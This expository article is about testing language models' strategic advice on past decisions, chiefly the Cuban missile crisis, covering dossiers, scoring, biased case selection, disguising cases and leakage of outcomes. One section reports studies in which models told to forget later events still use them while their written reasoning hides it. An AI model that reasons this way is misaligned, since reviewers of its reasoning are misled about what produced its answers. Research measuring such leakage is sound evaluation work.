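# Testing strategic advice on past decisions and counterfactual history

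## How a past decision becomes a test of advice

Strategic advice is advice about choices whose results depend on how other people respond, such as whether to blockade an island, join an alliance, or give way in a dispute. Governments have begun to put such questions to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and someone has to judge the answers. One way to judge them is to test the model on a real past decision. The tester describes the problem as it stood at the time, withholds everything that came later, asks the model what to do, and compares its answer with what happened. Armies and universities have trained people with versions of this exercise for more than a century.

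A test starts with a past decision in which a person or committee could have chosen differently. The tester sets an as-of date, the date at which the adviser has to answer, and excludes anything learned later. From the records, the tester compiles a dossier of the evidence available to the decision-makers on that date, including its gaps and mistakes. The tester may list the options people debated at the time or let the adviser come up with its own, which is closer to real advising but harder to grade. The adviser makes a recommendation and forecasts what will follow from different choices. The tester reveals the actual decision and the outcome only after the adviser has answered, and a human or machine then grades the answer.

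The outcome is easy to hide from a person who has never heard of the case, but language models' training text covers most famous cases. A model's training text ends at a date called the training cutoff. If the as-of date falls before the cutoff, that text may include the outcome, which may then influence the model's advice without being mentioned. This is called leakage. Decisions made after the cutoff avoid the problem, but many are too recent to have produced a result.

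### The missiles in Cuba

The Cuban missile crisis is a good case to study because so many of the documents survive. On 14 October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Four days later, in *Memorandum by McCone, October 18*, CIA director John McCone asked the intelligence agencies to analyse three courses of action. The United States could accept the missiles and do nothing, blockade the island, or attack, with options ranging from a strike on the known missiles to an invasion.

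A test could use the afternoon of 20 October 1962, when President Kennedy met his National Security Council, as its as-of date. The JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) contain much of what a tester needs. Briefers told the council that sixteen medium-range missiles could be fired about eighteen hours after an order. Kennedy noted that about fifty would be operational by mid-December if he blockaded Cuba without attacking the missile sites. McCone admitted that nobody knew for certain whether the nuclear warheads had arrived.

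A dossier for that afternoon has to include McCone's doubt and leave out the Lunas, short-range missiles that American photo analysts first spotted on 25 October. According to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, policymakers in Washington learned only in 1992 that nuclear warheads for the Lunas had been on the island all along. If the tester moves the as-of date back a month, to 19 September, the adviser has to foresee the missiles before anyone asks what to do about them. On that day, the CIA's Board of National Estimates published its conclusion that the Soviets were unlikely to put strategic offensive weapons in Cuba, as Smith (2007) recounts in *The Perils of Analysis*.

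Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, argued for the blockade. He granted that it would be slow, would cause serious political trouble at home and might make the country look weaker, but he thought it less likely to provoke a Soviet reply that ended in general war. He also expected that the United States would have to give something up to get the missiles removed, probably its own missiles in Turkey and Italy. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted an air strike within days. He said the chance to destroy the missiles would be gone once the Soviets had camouflaged them. McNamara answered that the planned strike of 800 sorties would kill several thousand Russians, destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best, and very probably lead to an invasion. Others wanted a mixture, including McCone, who favoured a blockade with a 72-hour ultimatum and bombing to follow.

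Kennedy chose the blockade and told the military to be ready to strike the missile sites within about three days. The Office of the Historian's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, a State Department account, describes what followed. Kennedy announced a naval "quarantine" on 22 October. Some Soviet ships turned back, but work on the missile sites continued, and by the 26th he was telling his advisers that only an attack seemed likely to remove the missiles. On the 27th he publicly offered to promise not to attack Cuba, and his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would soon remove its missiles from Turkey. The next morning Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, announced that he would dismantle the missiles in Cuba and return them to the Soviet Union.

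### Why the outcome is no answer key

We can't mark "blockade" as the right answer just because Kennedy chose it and the missiles left. The ships at sea did not stop work on the missile sites. The settlement came after a week of pressure, when the United States was preparing an attack and had offered two concessions, one of them close to what McNamara had said on the 20th it might have to give up. An adviser who wrote "blockade, and offer nothing" would match Kennedy's decision but miss much of the reason the crisis ended well. Luck may also have played a part. And nobody saw what would have followed an air strike or doing nothing, so we can't tell from the record whether the blockade was better than either.

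Kennedy and his advisers did not all want the same things during the Cuban missile crisis. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, would have offered to leave the American naval base at Guantanamo, but Kennedy sharply refused. Douglas Dillon, the Treasury Secretary, held that the missiles were not negotiable because the United States would have to give up too much in any bargain for their removal. Two advisers can agree on every forecast and still recommend different things if one cares more about allies and the other more about the risk of war. A fair test therefore has to state the aims or require the adviser to state them. Military schools face the same difficulty in tactical decision games, where the player reads a situation and drafts orders. *Using Tactical Decision Games as a Cognitive Assessment and Development Tool* (Biggs and Anderson, 2025) describes how experts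 usually examine the orders and debate the best course of action.

Before grading advice, the tester has to decide which of three abilities to measure. The simplest is forecasting what will happen, such as whether a Soviet ship will try to force its way past the blockade line this month. Forecasting what each option would cause is harder, because the option may never be taken. An example is whether the Soviets will move against Berlin if the Americans bomb the sites. The third ability is choosing well given the aims, which requires both kinds of forecast and a sense of how much each result matters.

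Forecasting is by far the easiest of these abilities to score, but there is some evidence that models good at it are not necessarily good at the others. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on a computer strategy game in which the experimenters could return to a saved position, change one thing and play on. Models that forecast the game well did not reliably predict what a change would do. In the main setting, nine of the eleven were clearly worse at estimating the size of the effects than a model that always answered "no effect", and they revised their forecasts about as much for sham changes as for real ones. Forecasting skill alone also failed to identify the models whose advice helped a player. A game is much simpler than a superpower crisis, and the gap between these abilities may be wider or narrower in diplomacy, but a good forecasting score is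 still a poor substitute for scoring the advice itself.

### Putting numbers on a forecast

Forecasts made in words are hard to grade. *Accuracy of Intel Estimates*, a CIA article, gives the example of analysts who predict 500 missiles when the true figure turns out to be 510. That is presumably close enough, but it is unclear how many more missiles would make the estimate wrong. Words of likelihood are even harder to grade. In an estimate of 20 October 1962, which the CIA later published, analysts wrote that the Soviets "might risk violent encounters" at the blockade line, a claim that no event could have proved wrong.

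The usual remedy is to ask for a probability and apply the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast made with certainty scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, while answering 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25. Squaring the error gives advisers a reason to state the probability they believe. If an adviser believes the chance is q but states p, the adviser should expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

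The analysts of 1962 gave no numbers, but their words can be converted using a scale that Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates, proposed two years later. On that scale "almost certain" meant about 93% and "probable" about 75%. On 19 October, in *Soviet Reactions to Certain U.S. Courses of Action on Cuba* (1962), in Teaching American History's edition, the analysts judged that the Soviets would "almost certainly" exert strong direct pressure elsewhere to end a blockade. Berlin was the obvious place, but it stayed quiet, so the forecast scores 0.93², or about 0.86, which is terrible when a perfect score is 0. A day later they had softened the forecast to say that the Soviets would "probably", at some stage, threaten or harass the routes into Berlin, which scores 0.75², or about 0.56. They also wrote that the Soviets would not, at least at first, resort to major force around Cuba. Read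 as 93% confidence, that forecast scores 0.07², or about 0.005. McNamara relied on it when he argued for the blockade.

The analysts could fairly object to the 0.56, because Khrushchev gave way six days after Kennedy's announcement and "at some stage" had no deadline. To be scored, a forecast needs a date and an exact description of what counts.

Three forecasts are also far too few to check calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: of all the events to which an adviser gives 80%, about 80% should happen. Checking this takes many forecasts, and therefore many cases. Calibration is also not enough to make an adviser useful. If some kind of event happens one time in twenty, an adviser who always says 5% will be perfectly calibrated but no help. Li and colleagues therefore credit a model only for how much it beats a reference forecast, such as the usual frequency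 of the event. They can count that frequency in their game, but nobody can count it for Soviet replies to an American blockade of Cuba.

### Soldiers and officials as the first subjects

The oldest exercise related to this test is the staff ride, in which officers study a campaign and then walk the ground where it took place. Armies have run staff rides since at least the mid-nineteenth century. In *The Staff Ride*, Robertson (1987) dates the American version to the summer of 1906, when Major Eben Swift took twelve student officers from Fort Leavenworth to Georgia. Robertson divides the exercise into preliminary study, field study and a final discussion that connects the two. He insists that students arrive knowing the basic course of events. This suits the goal of understanding why a battle went as it did, but it means the students already know who won.

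Decision-forcing cases come much closer. *Decision-Forcing Cases* (Gudmundsson, 2021) describes a class that gives each student the role of a particular person with a particular problem. In one case the student is Michelangelo in 1528, newly in charge of the fortifications of Florence. The reading includes a proposal for the walls that Machiavelli wrote shortly before his death in 1527, which is the sort of paper that belongs in a dossier. Students propose plans and defend them under questioning. In most classes the instructor then reveals the "historical solution", meaning what the real person did and what came of it. Some instructors wait several days to reveal it, and a few never do. Gudmundsson held the chair in case teaching at Marine Corps University from 2007 to 2017, and a participant writing in War on the Rocks puts the total at several hundred classes over those ten years.

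Civilians have their own version in *Thinking in Time* (1986), which Richard Neustadt and Ernest May based on their Harvard course on the uses of history. The book advises officials to list separately what is known, what is unclear and what is presumed, which is also a decent way to write a dossier. When somebody raises a historical parallel, they should list the differences as well as the likenesses. They should also ask what new fact would change their minds. The book's opening success story is the missile crisis. The minutes of 20 October show a parallel influencing the discussion, since Robert Kennedy wanted to begin with a blockade partly to avoid any likeness to Pearl Harbor.

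There is little evidence that these methods make people decide better. Robertson's guide cites praise from students and faculty and unanimous approval from commanders who had tried staff rides. The US Forest Service borrowed staff rides from the army, and Harris, in *Do Staff Rides Help the Forest Service Move Toward Its Goal*, used focus groups to find their strengths and weaknesses. Gudmundsson explains how the cases work but offers no measurements. Neustadt and May drew on their classroom experience. People can enjoy an exercise, and feel wiser for it, without making a better decision the next time. The instructors were trying to teach, though, and teaching doesn't require grades reliable enough to serve as measurements.

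### A benchmark without outcomes

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), one of the better-known foreign policy tests for language models, does not use historical cases. Experts wrote 400 short scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, each with two or three possible responses. In one, Actor A has declared a border treaty void and must either accept the old line or send troops into the disputed area. The team then assigned real countries to the roles, which produced 66,473 questions, and tested seven models on them.

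The models differed a good deal. On escalation questions with two options, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended force about 17% of the time and a small Llama model about 45%, according to the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, a web page from CSIS, the Washington think tank behind the project. The advice also changed with the country receiving it. Three of the seven models told the United States and Britain to use force more than half the time, and none did so for China, India or Russia. Jensen and colleagues ran the commercial models in December 2024, so the figures are for systems now well out of date, though the method would work just as well on new ones.

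These findings describe models' preferences, and Jensen and colleagues say that the benchmark has no ground truth. A foreign ministry can use it to learn that one model is twice as likely as another to recommend fighting, or that the same model recommends it more often for London than for Beijing. Another advantage of invented disputes is that they have no outcome for a model to remember. But this also means nobody can look up whether Actor A's troops secured a better border or started a war, so nobody can say whether 17% was too low or 45% too high.

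## Choosing the decisions and reconstructing what was known

Unlike invented disputes, real decisions have outcomes, but testers can use only decisions with open records. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 papers, mostly by title and abstract, and found twelve that evaluated AI on foreign policy or on a stand-in such as the board game Diplomacy. There are so few partly because the records of real diplomacy are the ones states least want to release. Testers therefore end up with old cases from the few countries that open their archives, and they usually pick the famous ones.

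### Famous decisions are a strange sample

People write most about decisions that went badly or nearly did. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, the chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report on why the attacks of September 2001 came as a surprise, discusses Pearl Harbor and the Chinese attack in Korea in 1950, but gives only half a sentence to the removal of nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. That is reasonable in a report about an attack. But the removal was a considerable success that is easy to overlook because it ended without a disaster, and it would make a good test case.

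A sample with too many disasters favors advisers who overestimate risk. Suppose that one dispute in twenty ends in war, and a tester picks ten that did and ten that did not. An adviser who correctly gives every dispute a 5% chance of war gets an average Brier score of about 0.45 on this sample (lower is better). An adviser who always says 50% gets 0.25 and looks much better. Over all disputes of that kind, the first adviser would score about 0.05 and the second still 0.25. The tester could correct for this by weighting the cases, but that requires knowing how many disputes ended without war, and nobody keeps a list of those.

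The as-of date can also reveal the outcome. An adviser asked about the defences of Hawaii as of 6 December 1941 needs no intelligence reports to guess that the question is about the attack on Pearl Harbor the next day.

Historians judge which moments mattered partly by what came later. In 1965 the philosopher Arthur Danto imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knew everything that had happened so far. He argued that even this chronicler could not tell which events future historians would find significant, because their judgement would draw on things that had not happened yet. A Parisian on 14 July 1789 could see that a crowd had taken the Bastille, but could not have recognised it as a turning point without foreseeing the Revolution and a lasting change in how people thought about sovereignty.

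Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting History*, tested Danto's argument on 1,952,029 cables sent between the US State Department and its posts abroad from 1973 to 1979. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of these cables, about one in 1,100, for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official documentary record. To estimate how important each cable had seemed to the diplomats who wrote it, the team calculated a weighted sum of 22 pieces of information attached to it, such as its level of secrecy and whether the sender wanted the secretary of state to see it. They then checked how well this score predicted the historians' choices.

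The diplomats' sense of importance did help predict the historians' choices. When the team mixed the chosen cables with an equal number of others, the highest and lowest scores separated the two groups almost perfectly. In the full collection, though, the top-scoring cables were only four percentage points more likely to be chosen than the lowest-scoring ones. For 1979, the score marked 770 cables as historic. The historians had chosen 17 of those, along with 151 that the score missed. The team also trained a machine-learning model on the historians' choices from 1973 to 1978 and let it use the text of the cables. It did better, but still not well. It marked 200 cables for 1979, of which the historians had chosen 27, and it missed 141 others they had chosen. It ranked one chosen cable, about a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people, near the very bottom. The cable was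 unclassified and looked administrative, but scholars now see it as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights.

Some of these errors may be the historians', since they could not read two million cables and had no reason to print five on the same negotiation. Risi and colleagues found that 83 of the model's 173 wrong picks covered the same subjects as its right ones. The findings also concern cables rather than decisions. Even so, anyone who picks cases from a history book should expect most of what looked urgent at the time to be missing, and some of what is included to have looked routine.

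A safer method is to start from a list compiled before the outcomes were known, such as a national security council's agendas for one year, and to use every decision on it or a random selection. Most of these cases would be dull, as they should be in a sample chosen without regard to outcomes. Newly opened archives are another source. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes tournaments in which the organisers take recently released documents, give historians the background, and ask them to predict what the documents will show. Some archives make this easier by releasing papers on a timetable. The British National Archives, for example, withholds many government documents for twenty years, and scholars often know which files are waiting without knowing what is in them.

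### What belongs in the dossier

A document's date is only a starting point for working out what a leader knew. A cable sent on Monday may reach the foreign ministry on Tuesday and the minister on Friday, as two lines in somebody else's summary. What leaders read can also differ a lot from what their government holds. In 1996 and 1997, American intelligence agencies learned that Osama bin Laden headed his own terrorist group, with its own targets and commanders. The 9/11 Commission found that the national estimate on terrorism, which the agencies updated in 1997, left this out. The six-page estimate mentioned bin Laden in three sentences, one of which called him a "terrorist financier", and did not mention al-Qaeda. A test of advice to the president should use that estimate, while a test of intelligence analysis should use the underlying reports.

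The dossier should also include mistakes made at the time. According to the National Security Archive (2013), American analysts in 1962 mistook the Soviet FKR cruise missiles in Cuba, which had nuclear warheads, for Sopkas, a conventional coastal defense weapon. If an editor corrects the label, the adviser learns a fact that nobody in Washington had.

Deciding how much irrelevant material to include is harder. Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, studied how the Japanese attack of December 1941 could surprise a government that was reading Japan's secret codes. She distinguished signals, which are clues to a particular danger, from noise, the much larger mass of clues that point somewhere else or nowhere. Officials in Washington expected an attack but thought Southeast Asia the most likely target. Intercepted messages also showed Japanese interest in Hawaii. Wohlstetter wrote that a signal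 is "always crystal clear" only after the event, and officials at the time had to notice these messages among everything else.

Noise may not fully explain why officials in 1941 missed the attack on Pearl Harbor. Northridge, in *Pearl Harbor: Estimating Then and Now*, a CIA article released in 1993, also blamed national stereotypes and wishful thinking. If he was right, the officials might have missed the attack even with much less noise. A dossier can reproduce the noise, but an adviser who does not share their prejudices will find the case easier than they did.

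Anyone who compiles a dossier on Pearl Harbor knows that the attack came in Hawaii and will be tempted to pick out the messages about Hawaii. The warnings before September 2001 show how misleading this can be. In August 2001 the highest officials received a briefing article titled "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in the US", and two years earlier aviation security analysts had listed a suicide hijacking among several possible plots. These two papers make the attack look obvious only when they are separated from the rest of the record. Earlier briefing articles had titles such as "Bin Ladin Evading Sanctions" and "Taliban Holding Firm on Bin Ladin for Now", and the aviation analysts had judged a suicide hijacking unlikely because dead hijackers cannot bargain for the release of prisoners. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, testified that there were tens of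 thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of warnings about terrorist threats.

To guard against hindsight, editors might include everything that reached the decision-maker in the previous two weeks, in order of arrival, or a random sample if there is too much. They can then show the file to readers who do not know the case and ask what is about to happen. If most readers predict an attack on Hawaii, the file needs more noise. Language models can read far more than a student preparing for a class, so there is less reason to keep the file short.

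Even a careful editor may not remember how uncertain things felt. In the 1965 essay *Cuba and Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter wrote that the atmosphere of autumn 1962 was already almost as hard to recall as that of the weeks before Pearl Harbor. The 9/11 Commission observed that new documents make the facts clearer, while the uncertainty of the time becomes harder to imagine.

Records also have gaps, because officials destroyed a file, blacked out a page or never wrote anything down. It is better for an editor to mark a gap than to fill it with a guess, which may be wrong. Gill and colleagues give the example of Britain's First World War debts to the United States. At least one historian concluded that the issue effectively ended in 1940, as Churchill and Roosevelt grew close. Archives on both sides of the Atlantic have since shown that the debts continued to cause friction for decades, and Britain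 has still not paid them.

### October 1962, then and later

A short dossier for 20 October 1962, the as-of date suggested earlier, could contain:

- The photographs of missile sites under construction, which McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, reported to Kennedy on the morning of 16 October, and the briefers' count of missiles nearly ready to fire.
- The assurances that Soviet officials, including the foreign minister Andrei Gromyko, had given since the summer that Cuba had no Soviet nuclear missiles and would get none.
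- The CIA's September estimate that the Soviets were unlikely to send such missiles, which the photographs had just proved wrong.
- The analysts' forecasts of 19 and 20 October about how Moscow would answer a blockade or an attack.
- A list of open questions. Heitchue (2022), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, arranges the intelligence work of that week around such questions, including what Khrushchev intended, what the ships at sea were carrying and whether anyone had found the nuclear warheads.

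The Soviet assurances appear in a participant's recollections, which the Arms Control Association published long afterwards. A memoir like this can help the tester find the original papers, but it should not go in the dossier, because its author knew how the crisis ended.

The tester needs a second file, which the adviser never sees, for information that came out later. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* recounts that participants in the crisis began meeting at conferences in the late 1980s, and that American volumes and Russian archives had added a great deal by the late 1990s. The warheads for the Luna missiles came to light in Havana in January 1992, when General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the Soviet deployment, revealed that it had included tactical nuclear weapons. These are short-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield. The table draws mainly on the National Security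 Archive's account.

| Subject | What Washington thought in October 1962 | What it learned later |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads for the medium-range missiles | Nobody had found any, but planners assumed they were there | 36 had probably arrived by ship on 4 October |
| Tactical nuclear weapons | Planners discounted them, even after seeing launchers on 25 October | 98 in all: 80 warheads for cruise missiles, 12 for Luna missiles and 6 bombs for aircraft |
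| Soviet troops | Far fewer than there were | Almost 43,000 |
| Submarines | Nobody knew of nuclear torpedoes | Four nuclear torpedo warheads |

Another 24 warheads, for longer-range missiles, reached Cuba on 25 October and never left their ship. *Cuban Missile Crisis*, by Kristensen and Norris, gives a total of 158 Soviet nuclear weapons in Cuba, made up of these 24, the 36 and the 98. The second file needs dates as well, because some of the tactical warheads came on the same ship and so were not yet in Cuba on the 20th. Soviet troops unloaded them on the nights of 26 to 28 October, just as Moscow was deciding to withdraw the larger missiles.

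Some of the later evidence is still disputed. The commanders in Cuba could physically fire the tactical weapons without codes from Moscow, but it is unclear whether they had permission. A draft order of 8 September 1962 would have let them fire during an American attack if they could not reach Moscow. The defence minister never signed it, though Gribkov said the minister gave the permission orally. On 27 October, Moscow forbade any use without its orders. The National Security Archive concludes that Soviet forces would in all likelihood have used the weapons against an American landing.

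The air strike General Taylor advised on 20 October was already likely to lead to an invasion, and an invasion now looks like the start of a nuclear battle. It would be unfair to mark an adviser down for not knowing about weapons that nobody in Washington had found. But an adviser who asked what else the Soviets might have brought to Cuba deserves credit, since planners were already assuming that the missiles had warheads, though they hadn't seen any.

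Even the outcome later needed correcting. The United States ended the quarantine on the evening of 20 November, satisfied that the Soviets had kept their side of the deal. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that nearly a hundred tactical nuclear weapons were still in Cuba, and the last of them left on 1 December. A tester who graded the case in 1963 would have wrongly recorded that all the Soviet nuclear weapons were gone by the time the quarantine ended. Testers who choose very recent decisions because they fall after a model's training cutoff also risk recording the wrong outcome.

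### Disguising the case

If a model's training data may include how a case ended, the tester can try to hide which case it is. The simplest way is to replace names with labels, such as PLACE_1 for Cuba. In a more thorough method, one model masks the names and a second tries to identify the subject and date. If the second model succeeds, the first rewrites the text to remove telltale phrases, and the second tries again.

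Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, compared the two methods on earnings calls, in which company managers talk to investors. GPT-4o-mini could still name 67% of the companies after simple masking, and 9% after up to three rounds of the thorough method. A stronger model would presumably recognise more.

The disguise also removes information that an adviser legitimately needs. Wu and colleagues measured this on 2,488 calls held after the model's training cutoff, so the model could not remember the outcomes. They asked it to score how likely each company was to have its credit rating cut within a year. When the model read the original text, a score one standard deviation higher went with a 6.1-point higher chance of a cut. With disguised text, the figure was 4.7 points for simple masking and 4.9 for the thorough method. The scores from disguised text added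 nothing useful to the score from the original.

In their example, a company announces 10,000 layoffs, which is a bad sign at a struggling retailer but may be a sign of discipline at a rich technology company. After masking, both announcements become "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees". The team traced about 40% of the lost accuracy to passages that dropped out or that the model no longer picked as evidence, and the rest to the model reading the same passages differently.

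Testers can also replace names with other real names instead of blanks. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) recommends this because it preserves more of the text than a summary would, but notes that it somewhat distorts the meaning. The distortion could be large in diplomacy, because the foreign policy benchmark described earlier showed that models change their advice when the same dispute involves different countries. If a tester replaces Cuba with another island in the missile crisis, the model's advice may fit that island rather than Cuba.

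The Cuban missile crisis may be impossible to disguise. A superpower that secretly puts nuclear missiles on an island just off its rival's coast is recognisable under any name. The tester could remove the nuclear weapons, the island or the secrecy, but those are the facts that made the decision hard.

### A blinded pilot with 21 companies

In *From Checker to Forecaster*, Manchuliantsau (2026) tried blinding on business strategy. His system, RouteCast, uses a language model to propose the steps of a plan and fixed code to rank competing plans. For a pilot, he reconstructed early descriptions of 26 companies that joined the start-up programme Y Combinator between 2012 and 2014. He excluded five with mixed outcomes from the main analysis, leaving 6 successes and 15 failures. He removed names, web addresses, investors and obvious brand cues from the descriptions, then compared a language model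 that judged these blinded versions with one given the companies' identities.

He scored each judge by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Because AUC only compares successes with failures, it does not depend on how many of each the tester picked, which makes it more robust than the Brier score when a sample has too many disasters. But AUC does not measure calibration, since an adviser could halve every probability and keep the same AUC.

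The blinded judge had an AUC of 0.678, and the judge who saw identities had 0.761. With 6 successes and 15 failures, there are only 90 pairs of a success and a failure to compare, so the difference amounts to seven or eight pairs. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.419 to 0.897 for the blinded judge and from 0.515 to 0.944 for the other. They largely overlap, and the blinded judge's interval includes 0.5, the AUC expected from guessing. The result fits the idea that knowing the companies helped, but it is far too weak to show it.

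In the appendix, Manchuliantsau marks 4 of the 6 successes as recognisable, but only 2 of the 15 failures. A judge who knew nothing about business and ranked the recognisable companies above the rest would have an AUC of about 0.77, slightly better than the judge who saw the names. He acknowledges that distinctive facts can survive the masking and that hindsight may have influenced the descriptions. Successful start-ups become famous, but in foreign policy fame more often comes from disaster, so a model that recognised a disguised crisis could do well just by predicting trouble.

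## How knowledge of the outcome leaks into a model's answer

A model that recognises the missile crisis despite its disguise can recall how it ended. This is the most obvious kind of leakage, but information from after the as-of date can also reach an answer in other ways, some of which work even if the model has never read a statement of the outcome.

### Leaks through the training text

*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from leakage. A model has memorised an outcome if it can state the outcome when asked directly. That outcome may or may not leak into the model's other answers.

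Later text can also carry the outcome indirectly. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, point out that events after the as-of date produce both the outcome and the text people write later. A model trained on that text picks up information about the outcome even if the tester's question appears nowhere in it. For example, if someone removed every account of how the Cuban missile crisis ended from a model's training text, the remaining text from 1963 onwards would still show that no nuclear war had followed.

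Hindsight also changes which facts look important. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) gave a language model transcripts of company earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist yet, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. Other signs were less obvious. The words "pandemic" and "disease outbreak" were 3.6 times as common as in answers about risks for 2019. For Zoom, the video-call company, the model warned of competition as more companies moved to remote work. A good analyst could have written that in 2019, so nobody can prove that the warning is a leak.

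Sarkar and Vafa ran a clearer test, using outcomes nobody should be able to predict. They gave a model the biographies of candidates in US House elections decided by 0.5% to 2% of the vote, and it picked the winner 70–80% of the time. They also warn that text written before the as-of date can leak the outcome if somebody selected it later, for example by keeping only news about companies that survived.

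A date alone may be enough to bring hindsight about a period into a model's answer. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models monthly snapshots of the American economy, using the figures as first published, and asked them to forecast whether the market would rise or fall. The models received the same data with the true date, with no date and with a false date 66 months away. Jia measured how much more often a model predicted a fall in crisis months, such as those of autumn 2008, than in calm years.

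Adding the date to undated data widened this gap in all six of the models from 2026, in four of the five from 2025, and in none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure it. When the date was false, the models' pessimism tended to match the false date rather than the data. In a second version of the test, on interest rates, adding the date widened the gap by up to 63 percentage points.

A dossier headed "20 October 1962" could have the same effect. The model may treat the papers as the record of a narrow escape from nuclear war before it reads the first document, and so give more cautious advice.

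### Leaks through search

If the adviser can search the web, the tester normally sets the search engine to return only pages from before the as-of date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this filter in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They used Google's date filter to collect about a hundred pages for each of 393 questions with known answers from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A language model then rated every page for information from after the as-of date. On Google, 71% of questions had at least one page with a major clue, and 41% had at least one page that gave away the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

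Many of these pages were old but had changed since. For a question from November 2021 about North Korean missile tests, Google returned a database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text contained no later information but whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as its last update but described Finland joining NATO in 2023, so checking a page's stated date does not solve the problem. A model can also infer an outcome from what a page omits. If a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and mentions no war, the model can conclude that there was none by 2024.

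These leaks greatly improved the forecasts. On 93 yes-or-no questions, a model that read only clean pages averaged a Brier score of 0.242, barely better than answering 50% every time. With the pages that contained major clues or the answer, its score fell to 0.108. El Lahib and colleagues used only questions for which at least one page gave away the answer, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller. Leaks are more common for older questions, because pages have had longer to change. About 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 contained later information, against 27% for 2025.

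Even after the edited pages are removed, the selection and order of search results can reveal what happened. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "October 7" with a filter for pages from before 2022. The top results included articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the date became associated with the Israel-Hamas war only in 2023. A similar search for "June 18" returned mostly ordinary pages about the date.

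Search matters most in tests on recent decisions. For the Cuban missile crisis, a tester would do better to supply the dossier and turn search off, since nearly everything on the web about October 1962 dates from decades later. When the adviser needs to search, testers usually limit it to an archive frozen before the outcome.

### Telling a model to forget

The easiest way to keep a model from using what it has memorised is to tell it to ignore everything after the as-of date. This is simulated ignorance, as opposed to the true ignorance of a model that never had the information. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. Of these, 201 had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs and 276 after the latest. The models were told to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction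 worked, they should have done about equally well on both groups.

The models scored much better on the older questions. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores that existed without it. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, the closest match to strategic advice. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress because the training data contains so much about them.

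Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the problem. An automated check that agreed well with human readers found no reference to later events in more than 98% of the reasoning the models wrote under the instruction, yet the gap in scores remained. Three of the nine were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Their reasoning was slightly cleaner and more coherent than the other six models', but their gaps were larger: 0.086 against 0.064 when they answered directly, and 0.097 against 0.067 when they wrote out their reasoning. Li and colleagues think that training for correct answers and well-behaved reasoning teaches a model to build a respectable argument for an answer it already has. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and three models is a small sample.

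It is hard to tell from a single answer whether a model used knowledge of the outcome. In one of their examples, a Gemini model was asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. Its reasoning suggested a starting point of 10–20% because ceasefires within a year are rare, and its final answer was 4%. Knowledge of the outcome may have lowered the estimate, but a sensible forecaster without that knowledge could also have answered 4%.

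The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. A model that followed its instructions perfectly would forecast every question from the start of 2023. The older questions resolved within about sixteen months of that date, and the newer ones at least two years after it. Events further in the future are usually harder to forecast, so even this model might show some gap. Li and colleagues report that human forecasters found the two groups about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, but those people answered within two weeks of each question opening and had access to current news.

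Liu and colleagues measured leakage more directly, though in models that are now old. For share prices and the dates of events, including disasters such as the wreck of the Costa Concordia, they first checked that a model could recall the fact when asked outright. They then told it to suppose that today was an earlier date and asked again. Two other tasks asked for facts about a topic, or notable research papers, from before a given date. The table shows how often the answers used later information, first when the model was given only the pretended date and then when it was also told not to use anything after that date.

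| Leakage rate, without → with the instruction | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price a year ahead | 87% → 7% | 87% → 44% | 36% → 6% |
| Date of an event, asked as of a week before | 67% → 38% | 60% → 27% | 97% → 98% |
| Date of an event, asked as of a year before | 12% → 4% | 28% → 2% | 86% → 72% |
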